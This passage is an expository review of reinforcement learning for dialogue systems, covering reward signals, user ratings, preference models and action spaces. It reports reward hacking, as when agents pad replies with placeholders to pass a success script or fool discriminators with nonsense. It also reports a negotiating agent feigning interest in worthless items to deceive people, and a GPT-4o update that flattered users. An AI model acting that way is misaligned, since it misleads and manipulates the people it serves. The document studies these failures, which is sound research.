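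Assigned goals aren't reliable either. In *Learning from Real Users* (2015), Pei-Hao Su, Vandyke and colleagues estimate that paid callers fail to follow their instructions at least 20% of the time. A caller told to get a restaurant's phone number and address might forget about the address and hang up satisfied. The automatic check then records a failure, although the system answered every question. The 2013 Cambridge system learned only from calls where the check and the caller agreed, which wasted the other calls and still required a known goal. Relying on the caller alone is also a problem because, as Su points out in *Reinforcement Learning and Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (2018), asking for feedback can be intrusive and the answers vary a lot in reliability.

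This reward also leaves out most of what callers care about. For example, it counts turns rather than words, so a policy could raise its reward by reading out every detail of a restaurant at once, if its list of acts allowed that.

Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, had proposed a broader measure:

Performance = α · Z(κ) − Σ wᵢ · Z(cᵢ)

Here κ is task success, corrected for chance agreement. The cᵢ are costs, such as the number of utterances or of repairs after a misunderstanding, and Z puts κ and the costs on a common scale. The weights α and wᵢ come from a regression that fits the formula to users' answers in a satisfaction survey. In an invented example with 16 users, repairs got a weight of 0.78 and success 0.40, so a train-timetable agent that needed fewer repairs scored higher than a more accurate one.

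Some researchers later used this measure as a reward. Its advantage is that its weights come from users instead of a designer's intuition, but κ still requires a known goal. According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), the formula can predict ratings but can't distinguish between groups of users.

### Predicting success without the goal

Su and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict success from the conversation alone. After each turn, the network takes in 617 numbers. Of these, 575 describe the belief state, and the rest encode the user's act, the system's act and the turn number. At the end of the call, the network outputs a probability of success, and the policy receives the 20 points if that probability is above 0.5.

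The training examples came from a simulator, which has access to each user's goal and can therefore label every conversation. Su and colleagues expected the network to work with real callers too, because simulated users state everything they want, so a conversation with one fails only when the system misses a request. The network should therefore learn to compare requests with answers, and should not penalise the system when a caller forgets to ask for the address. After training on 18,000 conversations, it labelled over 93% of new simulated conversations correctly.

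The team then trained policies on 500 calls with paid callers. A baseline that used the 2013 rule needed about 850 calls to get 500 usable ones. In 300 test calls for each method, callers reported success 89.5% of the time with the network's policies and 84.9% with the baseline's. The difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.10), but matching the baseline was enough to show that a system can learn without knowing its callers' goals. The system still needed a simulator to produce the labels.

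### Asking for a rating only when uncertain

Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, did without the simulator. Their system learns the policy and the reward at the same time, from the same calls:

1. An LSTM compresses the finished call into 64 numbers. The team had trained it on 8,565 earlier calls to reconstruct each turn from those numbers, which requires no ratings.
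2. A Gaussian process compares the 64 numbers with those of calls that users have already rated, and estimates the probability of success.
3. If the probability is between 0.15 and 0.85, the system asks whether the caller found all the information they were looking for. The answer determines the reward and becomes a new training example.
4. Otherwise the system uses its own estimate and doesn't bother the caller.

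The probability of success is

p = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

where μ is the Gaussian process's score for the call, σ is its uncertainty about that score, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Suppose the score is 1.5. If the call resembles many rated ones and σ is 0.3, p is 92% and the system doesn't ask. If the call is unusual and σ is 2, p falls to 75% and it does. The model also includes a noise term, so one careless rating has less influence on the estimates for similar calls.

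The table shows how often callers reported success at two stages of training, averaged over three policies per method.

| Source of the success signal | Calls 400–500 | Calls 500–850 |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's rating, if it agrees with the known goal | 85.0% | – |
| Network trained on simulated calls | 89.0% | – |
| Caller's rating after every call | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| Gaussian process, asking only when uncertain | 91.7% | 90.9% |

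The last three methods did not differ significantly in calls 400 to 500. Over the longer run, the Gaussian process did significantly better than asking for a rating after every call, presumably because it smoothed out inconsistent ratings. It needed about 150 rating requests in 850 calls, roughly 700 fewer per policy.

However, the reward model's errors were mostly failures mistaken for successes. Among the 2,096 calls where it didn't ask the caller, it recognised essentially all the successes but only 52% of the 204 failures. The policies therefore earned the 20 points for roughly 100 failed calls. Because the model doesn't ask when it is confident, these mistakes go uncorrected, and a policy could in principle drift towards the failures the model overlooks. That did little harm here because failures were rare. The test also used the same question as the training, so a caller who forgot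 half the task still counted as a success.

### A classifier as the judge

Small talk has no task, such as finding a restaurant, whose result can be checked against a database. Conversation length is also an unreliable measure of quality, because people may leave out of boredom or for unrelated reasons, and may stay because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding them. The 2016 chatbot's three hand-written scores were guesses at what makes a conversation good. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2017) replaced them with a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell human replies from machine ones.

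The discriminator reads the recent conversation and a reply, and outputs the probability that a person wrote the reply. The chatbot learns by REINFORCE, with this probability as its reward. The discriminator trains alongside the chatbot, with real replies as positive examples and the chatbot's latest replies as negative ones. If the chatbot finds a trick that fools the discriminator, the discriminator can learn to detect it, whereas a fixed reward formula can't adapt.

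Giving every word in a reply the same reward can penalize words that weren't at fault. If someone asks for the chatbot's name and it answers "I don't know", the word "I" is penalized as much as the rest, although a good answer such as "I am John" also starts with "I". Li and colleagues therefore also scored partial replies. They had the chatbot complete each one five times at random and averaged the discriminator's scores for the completed replies.

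Training on this reward alone failed within a few hours. Once the discriminator could recognise nearly everything the chatbot wrote as machine-written, every reply got a low score. These scores discouraged bad replies but gave the chatbot no example of a good one, and it was very unlikely to find one by random sampling. Li and colleagues fixed this by alternating the REINFORCE updates with ordinary likelihood training on human replies.

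Judges preferred the chatbot trained on the discriminator's score to the mutual-information model in 62% of single replies, and the reverse was true in 18%. For short simulated conversations, the figures were 72% and 10%. The 2016 chatbot had won by a similar margin on whole conversations but was hardly better on single replies. This suggests that the discriminator's score reflects more of what people like in a reply, although Li and colleagues also changed how they filtered the training data and generated replies.

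A chatbot can fool a classifier without giving good replies. Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier to evaluate the chatbots, and the best adversarial one fooled it 9.8% of the time. A plain sequence-to-sequence model that sampled its words at random fooled it 37.2% of the time, because the randomness made its replies hard to classify. Some of those replies were incoherent, and one mostly repeated the word "objects". Li, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2018) warn in *Dialogue Generation* that a poor discriminator can lead a chatbot to produce nonsense. Even a perfect discriminator would only reward typical human replies, including "I don't know", which people often say.

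Task-oriented systems can use the same idea when the user's goal is unknown. In *Adversarial Learning of Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models* (2018), the discriminator compares the agent's whole conversation with successful human ones and gives a single score at the end.

### Learning from users' scores

MILABOT's users scored their conversations, which is a more direct measure than a classifier's output, but their scores were very hard to predict. The reward model that Serban and colleagues fitted to 4,340 conversations had a rank correlation of 0.19 with users' actual scores, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Its mean squared error was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for always predicting the average score.

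Part of the problem was the small amount of data. The scores also depended on much besides the replies, including speech-recognition errors and the user's age, mood and expectations. One misunderstanding at the end could spoil the score of an otherwise excellent conversation. A policy that learns from a model of such scores is mostly learning from noise. The policy that Serban and colleagues fitted directly to the model's predictions got the lowest user score of the six in the first live test.

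The crowd labels were far more plentiful, but annotators often overrated generic replies. A request to elaborate may be acceptable the first time, but the annotators saw at most the last four utterances, so they often couldn't tell how many times the user had already heard it. Serban and colleagues lowered the labels for such replies by hand, so the learned reward still contained hand-written rules.

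### Reading approval from the user's words

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, looked for signals that users give without being asked. They put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's reply. They used these to compute rewards for positive sentiment in the user's words, a change from negative to positive sentiment, longer conversations, more words typed, and laughter, measured by counting "ha"s. They also rewarded chatbots for asking questions and for giving replies similar in meaning to what the user had said. A chatbot can earn the question reward whatever the user does, and could probably earn the similarity reward by repeating the user's message.

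The chatbots learned from these logs by Q-learning, treating each word in a 20,000-word vocabulary as an action. Q-learning tends to overestimate values, and the problem was much worse here because the chatbots couldn't try anything new during training. Suppose all 20,000 words are really worth 0, but each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will then be about 4. A chatbot that talks to people while it learns would use that word, get a poor reaction and correct the estimate, but one that learns only from logs keeps the error and uses it to calculate other estimates.

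Jaques and colleagues' main remedy was a penalty for leaving the pretrained model, which had learned from film dialogue and Reddit conversations. For each word a in state s, the training objective adds up

r(s, a)/c + log p(a | s) − log π(a | s)

where p is the pretrained model, π is the policy in training, and c sets how strongly the penalty counts against the reward. On average, the last two terms equal minus the KL divergence between the two models, so the policy loses points as it moves away from p.

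If the policy gives a word a probability of 0.4, the penalty for using it is 0.69 when the pretrained model gives it 0.2, and 8.3 when the pretrained model gives it 0.0001. For a single choice of word, the best policy under this objective gives each word a probability proportional to p · exp(r/c). With c = 1, an extra reward of 2 makes a word about seven times as likely relative to the others. This can change which of several sensible words the chatbot uses, but a word that started at one in ten thousand stays below one in a thousand.

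They also made the value estimates more cautious by computing each one several times with random parts of the network switched off and using the lowest result. Some versions used a soft form of Q-learning, which replaces the maximum over next words with a smoother average.

Ninety crowdworkers chatted with the resulting chatbots and rated them from 1 to 7 on five qualities.

| Training method | Quality | Fluency | Sum of five ratings |
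|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, no penalty | 1.87 | 2.36 | 10.9 |
| Q-learning with penalty | 2.38 | 3.24 | 14.0 |
| Soft Q-learning with penalty | 2.33 | 3.73 | 14.7 |

(The paper prints 11.91 for the first sum, but the five ratings add up to 10.92.)

Without the penalty, the chatbot learned to ask a question in every reply and to use the maximum of 30 words and punctuation marks. One of its questions was "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, the chatbots wrote plausible English and became more cheerful and polite. The improvement over the unpenalised methods was significant.

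However, Jaques and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the penalised chatbots got no better quality ratings than the pretrained model they started from. Users reacted more positively to them, so training did increase the reward, but the reward was not a good enough measure of quality. For example, when asked what was up, one of these chatbots said it wasn't sure but was glad to see the user, which was friendly and fluent but barely answered the question.

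The researchers also trained chatbots on one reward at a time, each with the penalty. The one trained on users' sentiment had the highest total rating, 15.4 out of 35, and the one trained on users' upvotes and downvotes had 13.0. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is tentative. Users had rarely voted, despite being instructed to, so there were few votes to learn from.

### Rewards from comparisons

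People are better at saying which of two things they prefer than at scoring each one. Su and colleagues noted this in 2016 but considered it too costly to have users rank pairs of dialogues. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI made comparisons the standard source of reward for language models, first for continuing and summarising texts and then, with InstructGPT in 2022, for following instructions in general.

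In this method, a labeller reads two replies to the same message x and picks the better one. A reward model, usually a pretrained language model with a single number as its output, learns to minimise

−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

where y₊ is the reply the labeller preferred, y₋ is the other, and σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the scores are 2 and 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the labeller prefers the first reply. The language model then trains by policy gradients to maximise

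r(x, y) − β · [log π(y | x) − log p(y | x)]

The second term is again the penalty for moving away from the pretrained model, with β replacing c. The OpenAI researchers credited this penalty to Jaques and her colleagues. In InstructGPT, p was the pretrained model after further training on human demonstrations.

So the penalty outlasted the hand-written formulas. With comparisons, nobody has to define a good reply in advance, and a large pretrained model can learn labellers' preferences from far fewer examples than a network that starts from scratch. But the reward model also learns the labellers' mistakes. The summarisers from 2019 mostly copied sentences from the source text, and their developers suspected that labellers had relied on simple rules of thumb. Labellers can also overrate generic replies, as MILABOT's annotators did.

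### Automatic checks, checklists and thumbs

For tasks with a definite result, training has gone back to something like the old reward for task success. A program checks the outcome, for example whether an SQL query returns the right rows or an airline booking ends up in the right state. Such rewards are hard to fool if the check is complete. But Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *CM2* that these rewards don't cover behaviour such as asking a clarifying question or keeping a helpful tone. They also consider a single score from a preference-trained reward model too opaque to guide a long, multi-step task.

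Their alternative is a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A language model writes several for each turn of a recorded conversation between a user and an agent with tools. In one example, the monthly payment for a van exceeds the user's $500 limit, and the question is whether the agent suggests a cheaper option instead of going on to write a caption. Each question has a weight, a quotation from the recording as evidence, and conditions for passing. A second language model answers the questions during training. If the weights for a turn are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the agent passes only the first two items, it earns 0.8.

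Zhang and colleagues chose yes-or-no questions because a language model's open-ended scores vary at random, and training can amplify small differences between them. Writing the checklists cost about ten cents per conversation. The agent, an eight-billion-parameter model, trained on 8,000 examples with simulated versions of more than 5,000 tools. Compared with imitation training alone, this training raised its score by 8 points on τ²-Bench (a successor to τ-bench), 10 on BFCL-V4 and 12 on ToolSandbox, two other tests of tool use. These tests do not use the training checklists, so the gains are good evidence that the agent learned more than how to get high scores from the judge.

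The user's messages come from the recording and don't change with the agent's replies, so training has to stop early if the agent fails an item that the next message depends on. A checklist based on one recorded solution may also penalise a different solution that works equally well, and it can't catch faults that nobody listed.

The user votes that were too rare in 2019 have since become plentiful. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI says the update's changes weakened its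 primary reward signal. According to the statement, which Willison (2025) also quotes, several changes, including the new reward, had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination.

A penalty for drifting from the pretrained model offers little protection against this kind of failure, because flattery is normal English. Testing with users didn't catch it either. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some of OpenAI's testers had found the model slightly "off", but the company released it because users in live comparisons liked it, which was much the same kind of approval the model had trained on. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which a thumbs-up on a single reply can't measure.

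## Acts, words or learned codes: the choice of action space

A reward can only change the choices a system makes, and the designer defines those choices. The film-ticket DQN chose among 39 dialogue acts. It could compare them all at every turn, but it could not explain a refund unless that act was on the list. A chatbot that chooses words can say anything its vocabulary allows, but ten replies of fifteen words each require 150 choices, each among thousands of words, with only a single reward at the end of the conversation to guide them.

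The paper on the 2016 chatbot calls a whole utterance one action, which understates the size of the problem. Because the log-probability of an utterance is the sum of its words' log-probabilities, REINFORCE makes the same update whether it treats the utterance as one action or each word as an action that earned the same reward. This kind of training is called word-level reinforcement learning.

### Long lists of acts

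A list of acts grows quickly when one act can carry several pieces of information. The system in *Sample efficient deep reinforcement learning for dialogue systems with large action spaces* (Weisz, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2018) recommends restaurants in Cambridge. For each of three slots, it can request a value, confirm one, or offer the user a choice between values. It can also ask for more input or say goodbye, which makes 11 acts. The other acts describe a restaurant. For each, the system picks the restaurant in one of four ways (the first match, for example, or an alternative to the last one) and includes or leaves out each of eight properties, such as the address and phone number. This gives 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 acts, or 1,035 in total. A ninth property would nearly double the total, to 2,059.

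Designers usually avoided this with a short list of summary acts. The Cambridge system has 15, because each of its four ways of describing a restaurant counts as one act, and hand-written rules decide which properties to mention. Designers must rewrite these rules for every new domain. The rules also depend on the belief state, so a recognition error can make them select the wrong properties.

Weisz and colleagues had the network learn both decisions. One set of outputs gives a probability to each of the 15 summary acts, and another gives a probability to each of the 256 combinations of properties. The probability of a full act is the product:

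π(act, combination) = π₁(act) · π₂(combination)

If the network gives "describe the first match" a probability of 0.5 and "address and phone number" a probability of 0.2, the full act has a probability of 0.1. For Q-values, the network adds the two parts instead of multiplying them. So 271 outputs cover all 1,035 acts, and anything the network learns about mentioning the phone number applies to all four ways of picking a restaurant. But it can't rank the properties differently for different ways of picking a restaurant in the same state.

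The training algorithm, ACER, combines a policy gradient with learned Q-values and a replay buffer. Like MILABOT's REINFORCE, it uses importance weights to learn from old conversations, but it caps the weights and corrects for the resulting bias. It also limits how far each update can move the policy. In some experiments, a hand-written mask blocked unsuitable acts.

In simulation without recognition errors, the full list took longer to learn than the summary list but led to about the same success rate. A Gaussian process could also learn the full list, and from fewer conversations, but one experiment took 8.63 days of computing, compared with 6.45 hours for ACER. When Weisz and colleagues trained both methods with 15% errors and tested them at various error rates, both did better with the full list, probably because the learned choice of properties could allow for errors, while the hand-written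 rules treated the belief state as correct.

Weisz and colleagues also collected about 900 calls from paid users. ACER succeeded in 88.7% of calls with the summary list and 89.1% with the full list, and the average length fell from 6.4 turns to 6.0. They call the gain in reward considerable, but it was only 0.44 points and individual calls varied by seven or eight points, so it could easily be chance. The clearer benefit is that nobody had to write the rules. The method still needs acts that resemble one another, and adding an act means retraining the whole policy.

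### Negotiating in words

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) built agents that bargain in free English instead of dialogue acts. Two parties divide five to seven items, which are books, hats and balls. Each party has private values for the items that add up to 10 points, so a hat might be worth 5 to one party and 2 to the other. When one of them declares a deal, both separately state who gets what. If the statements match, each party scores the value of the items it gets. If they don't match, or if the parties give up after ten turns, both score zero.

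The researchers first collected 5,808 negotiations between people on Mechanical Turk and trained a recurrent network to predict every word and the final division. The resulting agent wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. They then trained it by REINFORCE in negotiations with a fixed copy of itself. Each word it wrote counted as an action, with the return

R = γ^(T−t) · (r − μ)

Here r is the agent's score, μ is its average score so far, t is the word's position and T is the length of the dialogue. With γ = 0.95, a word 20 places before the last one gets 36% as much credit.

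When both copies learned at once, their messages diverged from human language, which is called language drift. The reward depends only on the final division, so any string of words that leads the other network to a good division is as useful as a proper sentence. REINFORCE also reinforces every word that came before a good deal, including the mistakes.

Lewis and colleagues used two remedies. They kept the partner fixed, so the learning agent had to negotiate with a network that had learned from people. They also made one supervised update on the human negotiations after every four reinforcement updates. This kept the drift small, at least as measured by the agent's perplexity on messages written by people, which rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Perplexity is the number of equally likely words that would be as hard to choose among as the actual next word, so a lower number means better predictions.

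They also tried planning with rollouts. Before each message, the agent wrote ten candidates, simulated the rest of the dialogue five times for each, and sent the one with the highest average score. In the table, failed negotiations score zero points.

| Agent | Points against the supervised agent | Deals | Points against people | The person's points | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
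| Supervised | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 92.9% | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

In negotiations with people, reinforcement learning outscored imitation only when there was a deal, averaging 6.4 points against 6.2. Over all negotiations, it lowered the average from 4.7 to 4.3, although the paper reports that it outperformed imitation. The agent with both methods outscored its human partners because it got better terms when there was a deal (8.0 points against 7.1), but 43% of its negotiations failed, which brought its overall average down to 4.6. People bargaining with each other averaged 6.0 points and reached a deal 80% of the time.

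Most of this comes from training against a simulated partner. The trained agents often rephrased the same demand at every turn, which worked on a network that gave in easily. People, who believed they were dealing with another person, often preferred to leave with nothing. The agents also sometimes opened a message with "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated their human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this worked in simulation because human messages that start by agreeing usually come at the end of a negotiation, so the partner network's training data contained few examples of anyone objecting to one.

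Some of the tactics also worked on people. Nobody had programmed the agent to feign interest in worthless items, but it did so in one negotiation where the two hats were worth 5 points each to it and everything else was worth nothing. It first asked for the books as well as the hats, then gave up the books as if this were a concession, and got all 10 points.

### Learning the acts from data

Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, looked for a middle way. (Zhao and Eskenazi had built the twenty-questions agent.) Their system first chooses a code for the whole reply and then writes the words that go with it. The code is a latent action, which means that the system learns its own set of codes from conversations and nobody defines what they stand for. If c is the conversation so far, z the code and x the reply, then

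p(z, x | c) = p(z | c) · p(x | z)

The first factor belongs to the code chooser and the second to the decoder, which writes the words. In the best versions, a code has ten parts, each with 20 possible values, so the chooser needs only 10 × 20 = 200 outputs to express 20¹⁰ different codes, or about ten trillion. The Cambridge system similarly covered a long list with two short sets of outputs, but here no designer had to specify the parts.

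Training has two stages. In the first, both networks learn from human conversations. The chooser draws a code for each context, and training increases

log p(x | z) − β · KL[p(z | c) ‖ uniform]

where x is the reply that a person gave and β is 0.01. The first term rewards the networks for making that reply likely. The second keeps the chooser from becoming too certain, because a chooser that always picks the same code can't discover a better one. When Zhao and colleagues left it out, their negotiating agent later reached 4.23 points instead of 7.27.

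They also tried the more usual way of training such models, in which another network derives a code from the human reply. The decoder then learns only from codes based on the reply itself, but in use it gets codes that the chooser picked from the context alone. The decoder handled these badly, with a perplexity of 80 in the negotiation task, compared with 5.35 for the simpler method.

The second stage is REINFORCE, and it changes only the chooser:

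∇J(θ) = average over sampled conversations of Σ ∇ log p(zₜ | cₜ) · Rₜ

The sum runs over turns instead of words. A conversation with ten replies of fifteen words has ten actions instead of 150, because the chooser draws all ten parts of each reply's code at once. The decoder stays fixed, so the reward can't directly damage its English, but the chooser can still pick an unusual code that the decoder turns into an odd sentence.

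Codes made of continuous numbers worked less well. REINFORCE was unstable with them, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that exploration produced codes unlike those the decoder was trained on. When each part of a code has a fixed set of possible values, every value at least appears in training.

### The same success rate, with and without English

The researchers tested the method on MultiWOZ, a collection of 10,438 conversations in six domains, including train bookings. The system gets the correct belief state and writes each reply. A script then checks whether the replies over the whole conversation gave the user a suitable recommendation and all the requested information. BLEU again measures similarity to the recorded replies.

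| Model | Success | BLEU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level, before reinforcement learning | 61.0% | 18.9 | 3.98 |
| Word-level, after | 79.1% | 1.4 | 17.11 |
| Latent actions, before | 57.4% | 19.1 | 4.05 |
| Latent actions, after | 79.2% | 12.8 | 5.22 |

Both kinds of training came close to the 82.3% that the human replies scored. But the word-level model did so by filling its replies with placeholders for train numbers, days and places, which the script counted as information, and one reply consisted of little else. The latent-action model gave a train's departure and arrival places and times, and offered to book it. Its BLEU score still fell by a third. Some of that drop could be language drift, but some probably reflects replies that gave more information than the recorded ones.

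Mixing in supervised updates worked less well here than in *Deal or No Deal?*. With one supervised update for every hundred reinforcement updates, the word-level model produced better English but earned less reward.

This test has no user, and as with the sentence-cluster agents, the conversation continues from the recording whatever the model writes. The experiment is good evidence that latent actions keep the language from degrading while training raises a scripted score. It doesn't show whether they help a system plan a conversation, which was the other reason for shortening the horizon.

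In the negotiation task, by contrast, a simulated partner answers each message. Zhao and colleagues also counted how many different replies each agent used across all test scenarios.

| Agent | Points before | Points after | Different replies before | Different replies after | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level | 3.75 | 7.61 | 109 | 5 | 8.23 |
| Latent actions | 2.65 | 7.27 | 58 | 202 | 6.14 |

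The word-level agent scored slightly higher with only five replies. It learned to keep insisting on the hat and the ball because the partner eventually gave in. Its training included one supervised update for every four reinforcement updates, the same remedy Lewis and colleagues had used. Supervised updates can keep sentences close to English, but they evidently don't prevent a policy from relying on a single tactic.

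The latent-action agent asked about the partner's preferences, varied its offers, and insisted on the most important items. This variety suggests that it depended less on a single weakness in the simulator, though it might still have depended on several. Both agents were trained and tested only with a simulated partner, and the scores in *Deal or No Deal?* show how much of a gain can disappear with human partners.

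### Why language models went back to words

Today's language models mostly use the action space that failed in 2019. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the default is to treat every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary as a possible action. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens.

This is easier than the size of the vocabulary suggests. A model with a perplexity of 4 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four words. REINFORCE samples from the model's own probabilities, so training almost never tries the rest of the vocabulary. The better the pretrained model, the more of its samples are fluent and relevant from the start. Zhao and colleagues' word-level networks had learned from a few thousand conversations, so they knew much less English when the reward began to change them.

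A strong generator is not enough, though. DialoGPT had trained on far more conversation and still learned to repeat the user's words when its reward favoured that. The other safeguard is a penalty for diverging from the pretrained model, which Jaques and colleagues applied to chatbots in 2019. Zhao and colleagues compared latent actions with word-level training that had no such penalty, which may explain part of the advantage they found for latent actions. A model that starts from a strong generator and is penalised for moving away from it has less need of a frozen decoder to protect its language.

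Codes also have drawbacks. Developers have to train the code chooser and the decoder together before reinforcement learning can begin, and the system can say only what the decoder has learned to produce from the codes. The older problem with lists of acts is that people ask a general assistant for almost anything, and nobody could write down all the appropriate acts.

A direct comparison in current models supports this explanation, although it favours codes overall. Li, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions*, trained models to talk about pictures while playing a role or adapting to a particular user. Before each token, their policy picks one of 128 codes, instead of choosing directly among 152,000 tokens. A language model scored the replies, and each agent's score was divided by that of a reference reply. Averaged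 over four training algorithms, using codes raised this ratio from about 0.83 to 0.89 for a three-billion-parameter model, but only from 0.86 to 0.88 for a seven-billion-parameter one. The token-level versions were also fluent, and the larger gains were in harder qualities, such as keeping to a character's tone.

The larger model gained less, perhaps because stronger generators need codes less, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The latent-action version also needed extra training on a large corpus of text and images to learn its codes, which may account for some of its lead. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the codes mean.

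### Codes inside language models

Using one code per token reduces the number of options at each step but not the number of steps. A 200-token reply still takes 200 actions, so this design keeps only one of the two advantages that Zhao and colleagues wanted. *Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Actions* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) had introduced the design for text with Llama-3.1-8B. One network takes the next token in a text and assigns it a code. The language model learns to predict the token from the code and the preceding text, and a policy learns to predict the code without access to that token. Reinforcement learning then changes only the policy.

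On a set of 500 mathematics problems, this model scored 42.4% after reinforcement learning, compared with 38.2% for the ordinary version. Its lead was already larger before reinforcement learning, when the scores were 41.0% and 36.0%. The added networks had also been trained on up to 200 billion tokens, so it's hard to attribute the difference to a better action space for learning from reward.

Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri (2026), in *OLLM*, give a small language model ten options for each token. They argue that ordinary word-level training still risks faults such as switching between languages, and that these would be rarer if the policy could choose only among options learned from good text. If a perfect chooser picked the option at every step, their model would solve about 70% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 51% for a conventionally fine-tuned one. They leave reinforcement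 learning to future work. *INTACT* (2026) does use reward to train the part of the system that produces the codes, keeping the language model frozen, but its codes replace steps of written reasoning rather than moves in a conversation.

The closest successor to the 2019 method makes one decision per utterance. In *Dialogue Action Tokens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) froze Llama-2-7B-chat and trained a small planner to steer what it writes. Before each utterance, the planner reads the language model's summary of the conversation and outputs 64 numbers. A fixed matrix turns these into two artificial tokens, which go in front of the conversation. The planner first learned to reproduce the model's normal behaviour, then learned from 10,000 simulated three-round conversations.

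The conversations took place in Sotopia, where two language models play characters with goals, such as dividing shared property, and another model scores them. The planner raised the average score from 3.24 to 3.59 with its training partner, and from 3.25 to 3.73 with a newer one. GPT-4 scored 3.53 and 3.65. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.14, so the gain over the unsteered model is probably real, but the lead over GPT-4 could be chance. Li and colleagues caution that conclusions about the system's social skills would require people to test it.

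Other researchers have tried to learn the larger units from data. *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* (2024) describes a system that learns a set of dialogue strategies from raw conversations, then uses the same conversations to improve how it chooses strategies and words its replies. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), a controller inside a sequence model shortens the horizon by holding each code for several steps. However, that model learned from the action sequences of simulated agents, not from text. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* notes that latent actions for language models have so far worked only at moderate scales.

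### Tool calls as acts

Structured actions have returned in the form of tool calls. The agent that Zhang and colleagues trained with checklists reasons in text and then either replies to the user or calls a tool. A call such as find_films(actor="Jim Carrey", decade="1990s") has a name and a set of values, as a dialogue act does. It also has to be exact, because a program will carry it out.

The list of tools is much easier to extend than the old lists of acts. A DQN needs a new output unit for every act, but a language model reads a description of each tool and writes the call as text, so a developer can add a tool without changing the network. One model can therefore train with thousands of tools. It may still use an unfamiliar tool badly, but a name like "find_films" gives it some information about what the tool is likely to do.

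Some of the old safeguards have also returned. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes decoding methods that block any token that would break the required format or name a nonexistent tool. They do much the same job as the mask in the Cambridge restaurant system. Very short lists of actions are back in use too. *Multi-Head Latent Control* (2026) adds a small classifier to a frozen language model. The classifier uses the model's internal activity to select one of four actions: ask for clarification, use a tool, decline to answer, or answer directly. A second classifier determines whether to hand the problem to a stronger model.

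But tool calls are only a partial return to dialogue acts. During reinforcement learning, the model still produces each call token by token, and training adjusts the probabilities of those tokens. The structure makes the call easy to check and execute, but it doesn't shorten the sequence of choices. The agent still needs free text to talk to the user, since no list of tools covers everything a person might ask.

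## Assigning credit across turns when the policy is a pretrained language model

An agent that asks a customer two questions and then makes a booking may write several hundred tokens, and often its only reward depends on whether the booking was right. Q-learning suits delayed rewards because it passes the value of a success back one step at a time, as it did for the film-ticket agents. But developers mostly train language models with policy gradients.

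### Word probabilities on the wrong scale

Li and colleagues argued that a chatbot's pretrained weights are a poor starting point for Q-learning. A pretrained generator outputs word probabilities, but a Q-network outputs expected returns, which can differ from those probabilities by orders of magnitude. Policy gradients don't have this problem, because the policy is itself a set of word probabilities.

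Suppose a film-search system has written "Which actor do you" and can choose among three next words. The Q-values below are invented and are based on a reward of 20 points for success, minus one point per turn.

| Next word | Pretrained probability | Log-probability | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| like | 0.60 | −0.5 | 15.0 |
| want | 0.39 | −0.9 | 15.2 |
| purple | 0.01 | −4.6 | 14.0 |

If the log-probabilities are used as initial estimates of the Q-values, they are all too low by 15 points or more, and correcting them requires large changes to weights that already produce good English.

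Even perfect Q-values would lose information about how likely each word is. "Purple" is 60 times less likely than "like", but its Q-value is only one point lower because the user would just ask the system to repeat the question. A system that chose words in proportion to exp(Q) would write "purple" 14% of the time. A system that always chose the word with the highest Q-value would write "want", but only if its estimates were accurate to about one point, and a real vocabulary has thousands of words like "purple".

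Li and colleagues didn't compare the two methods, but later researchers found several ways to keep Q-learning without giving up the pretrained probabilities.

### Letting the language model propose

The simplest approach is to have the language model write candidate replies and use Q-values only to choose among them. Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) did this in *CHAI* for an agent that sells second-hand goods. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on bargaining conversations about 6,682 Craigslist advertisements. At each turn, GPT-2 generates five replies, the program draws five prices, and a small Q-network scores all 25 combinations. The agent then samples one combination, with higher-scoring ones more likely.

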